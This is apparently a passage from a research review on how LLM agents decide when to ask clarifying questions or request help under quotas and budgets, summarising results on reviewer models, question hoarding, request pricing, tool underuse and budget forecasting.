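A second experiment gives clearer evidence about the choice of questions. The agent's own model reviewed each draft question before it was sent and could approve, replace or block it. In the full version, the reviewer could read the user's earlier replies word for word and a summary of progress. Under the same caps, this version removed 20% of the questions rated 4 or below but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. The demand on users' attention fell by 13%. Question value was 1.8 points higher than for unreviewed agents that asked equally often. Reward fell by 0.8 points, roughly as expected from asking fewer questions.

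Without the memory, review removed good questions as well as bad ones. Compared with unreviewed agents that required the same amount of attention, question value was 0.9 points lower and reward 0.7 points lower, although the difference in reward isn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The damage was worst for GPT-6-Astra on telecom tasks. With one question allowed, its average question value was 7.8 out of 10 without review, 3.6 with review alone and 8.2 with review and memory. In a follow-up in which the reviewer saw more of the recent conversation but still had no memory, 49 of GPT-6-Astra's 59 redundant questions were requests for a phone number the customer had already given.

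This is misplacement because the agent uses one of its few questions on something it could already know, then has none left for something only the customer can tell it. But the cause was poor record-keeping, not a strategic response to the cap.

Models made worse choices when they had to calculate the value of a question. In one variant, three GPT models listed the customer's possible needs, gave each a probability and chose the question they expected to reduce the uncertainty most. Under the same caps, they asked about as often as before, but their questions were worth 8.8 points less and their reward was 4.5 points lower. In an earlier run without caps, the models' estimates had no correlation with the judge's ratings among the questions the models approved. This may be partly because the estimates measured uncertainty rather than usefulness.

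Rating the questions an agent asks can't reveal the ones it should have asked. In the shopping tasks, the shopper withheld an average of 7.1 requirements. Agents learned 31% of these with no cap on questions, 28% with a cap, and 23% with a cap and memory review, although review raised the average value of their questions. The reviewer had mistaken options on product pages for the shopper's preferences, as if a list of available waist sizes showed which one the shopper wanted. Of the draft questions it blocked, 94.7% were about requirements the shopper had withheld, compared with 93.6% of those it approved, so by this measure its blocks were no better than random. Studies of abstention that score only the answers a model gives likewise can't detect answers it should have given but didn't.

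### Questions left unused

Agents left an average of 0.16 questions unused under a cap of one, 0.55 under a cap of two and 1.10 under a cap of three. This could mean that agents were hoarding questions or that they had nothing more to ask. On shopping tasks, agents without a cap asked only 1.3 questions on average, so much of an allowance of three would go unused even if they weren't hoarding.

Some of the results are evidence against hoarding. On shopping tasks, the attention cost was 10% higher with a cap of three than with no cap. Llama-4-Maverick asked 0.22 questions per task without a cap and about 0.58 with the cap. A cap can't cause extra questions by itself, so Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the higher attention cost to the prompt, which stated the allowance. Prompts that mention abstention can have a similar effect.

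Some agents also kept trying to ask questions after using up their limit. In the other three areas, the system eventually replaced such requests with a fixed message that the agent could make no further progress. For three GPT models, the rate of these messages was 6.2% when agents were allowed one question and 2.6% when they were allowed three.

The reviewer knew how many questions were left, so it could have blocked good questions to save the remaining ones for later. On shopping tasks with the three GPT models, it blocked 31% of drafts under caps of one and two and 26% under a cap of three. The difference should have been larger if the reviewer was strongly inclined to save questions, but the comparison is rough because under a looser cap the reviewer also sees drafts from later in the conversation.

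A revised rule told the reviewer not to block a useful question just to save some of the allowance. The share of drafts blocked fell from 29% to 10%, and reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2. But the revision also required the reviewer to give specific grounds for each block, so the improvement doesn't show that the reviewer had been blocking questions to save the allowance.

These results can't show whether agents hoard questions, because the study doesn't report when in a conversation they asked them. An experimenter could test for hoarding as with abstentions, by replaying the same conversation with one question left and with three.

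### Setting a price for each request

Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, trained agents to stay within a budget for help. The agents carried out simulated household tasks, such as finding an object that someone might have moved. At each step, they could call on a stronger model or a search over several possible actions. A separate model estimated the chance of success from the current state.

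The simplest rule is to ask for help whenever the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. This worked well for deciding when to give up on a task, but it failed for help with single steps. Help at a difficult moment raised the estimate, and the agent took over again. The estimate soon fell back below the threshold, and the agent asked for more help. In one example, this cycle kept the agent in states with little chance of success, while requests at random steps led to success by the tenth step.

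The rule fails because it ignores what happens after the request. Min and colleagues instead give one point for success and deduct r for each request. Let Δp be how much asking now raises the chance of success, and ΔM how much it raises the expected number of requests over the rest of the task, counting the present one. The agent should ask when

$$r<\frac{\Delta p}{\Delta M}.$$

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success in state A, and asking raises it to 36% but adds two requests in total. In state B, one request raises the chance from 60% to 75%. The gain per request is three percentage points in A and 15 in B. With r = 0.1, the agent should ask in B but not in A, although an agent following a rule based on difficulty would ask in A first.

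Min and colleagues set a penalty r for each request, calculate the best policy and the average number of requests it would make, then adjust r until that number meets the budget. They collect data on how the tasks unfold with and without help only once, so testing a new value of r takes minutes and requires no retraining. They then train a model to imitate the final policy's decisions. They report that about one request per task gave results comparable to help at every step, which took about eight requests.

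This procedure in effect searches for the penalty per request that corresponds to a given quota. As with a fixed penalty per abstention, the agent has no reason to save requests for later, but it can exceed the budget on a difficult task.

### Too few requests, or requests in the wrong places

Some agents rarely ask for help even when their budget allows it. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a stated budget and priced tools, including a keyword search for 18 units and a "deep research" tool for 260. Agents could answer one set of 115 questions only by using deep research, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used the tool on these questions when its budget was 202, which was too small. It used the tool on one question (0.9%) with a budget of 370 and on three (2.6%) with a budget of 644. In 64% to 79% of its attempts, it used no tools.

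This is clearly under-asking, because all 115 questions needed deep research and GPT-5.4 could not have used it on the wrong ones. A larger budget barely changed its behaviour. The tool runs a longer search rather than getting a person's help, but the agent faces a similar decision about when to use its limited budget.

In the main test, GPT-5.4 abstained on 45 of these questions for lack of evidence and never used deep research. Such an abstention can accurately report what the agent has found and still be avoidable. One question asked which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. With a budget of 480 units, GPT-5.4 used 228 on searches that required fewer units, then abstained with 252 left, eight too few for the tool that could have found the answer.

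Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on 72 questions that a basic search could answer. It used deep research on 1.4% of them with budgets of 90 and 240, and on 19.4% with a budget of 480. These results show that Gemini overused deep research, but not that it favored the wrong questions, because Wu, Gong and colleagues varied its budget only on these easy ones. It might have used deep research even more where it was needed.

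A fair test needs tasks that reward saving as well as tasks that reward spending. A scripted policy that had access to the answers and always chose the expensive option succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks in the benchmark, but on only 12.2% of those in the groups designed to reward saving.

Small models provide stronger evidence of misplaced requests. In *Learning to Ask*, Kim, Li and Lee (2026) let small models consult a larger model once per maths or coding problem. Before any special training, the small models did not consistently request help more often on harder problems, and they often requested it less. Their requests often reduced accuracy on the problems where they made them, and many left out information the larger model needed.

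The models were already poor at deciding when to ask for help, even without a quota to limit them. A call on one problem didn't use up a call on another, so a quota can't explain the low call rates on the hardest problems. Those low rates are also unlikely to have been sensible, because accuracy fell after calls, although the hardest problems aren't always the ones where help is most useful.

Training improved a model's decisions about when to ask for help. Kim and colleagues rewarded the model for asking for help with problems it had solved alone in at most 12 of 16 attempts, and for not asking on the rest. After training, it asked for help more often on harder problems.

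To ration requests, an agent also has to predict how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five frontier models in four settings, including a box-pushing puzzle and software repair. They replayed recordings of complete runs turn by turn, each time asking the model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of their warnings of failure came in the last fifth of the run.

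The predictions were still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that success was impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a small model on the box-pushing puzzle raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%.

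These forecasts were about resources such as tokens, money and time, and the agents could not request help, so applying them to quotas is an inference. Optimism could lead an agent to use up its allowance too quickly because it expects to finish soon. In the ten-question example, a model with one abstention that thought five questions remained, when ten did, would abstain below 22.5% confidence instead of 13.9%. But an agent that expects to succeed may also see no need to ask until it is too late for the answer to help. It would then finish with requests unused, and anyone who only counted those requests could mistake its overconfidence for hoarding.
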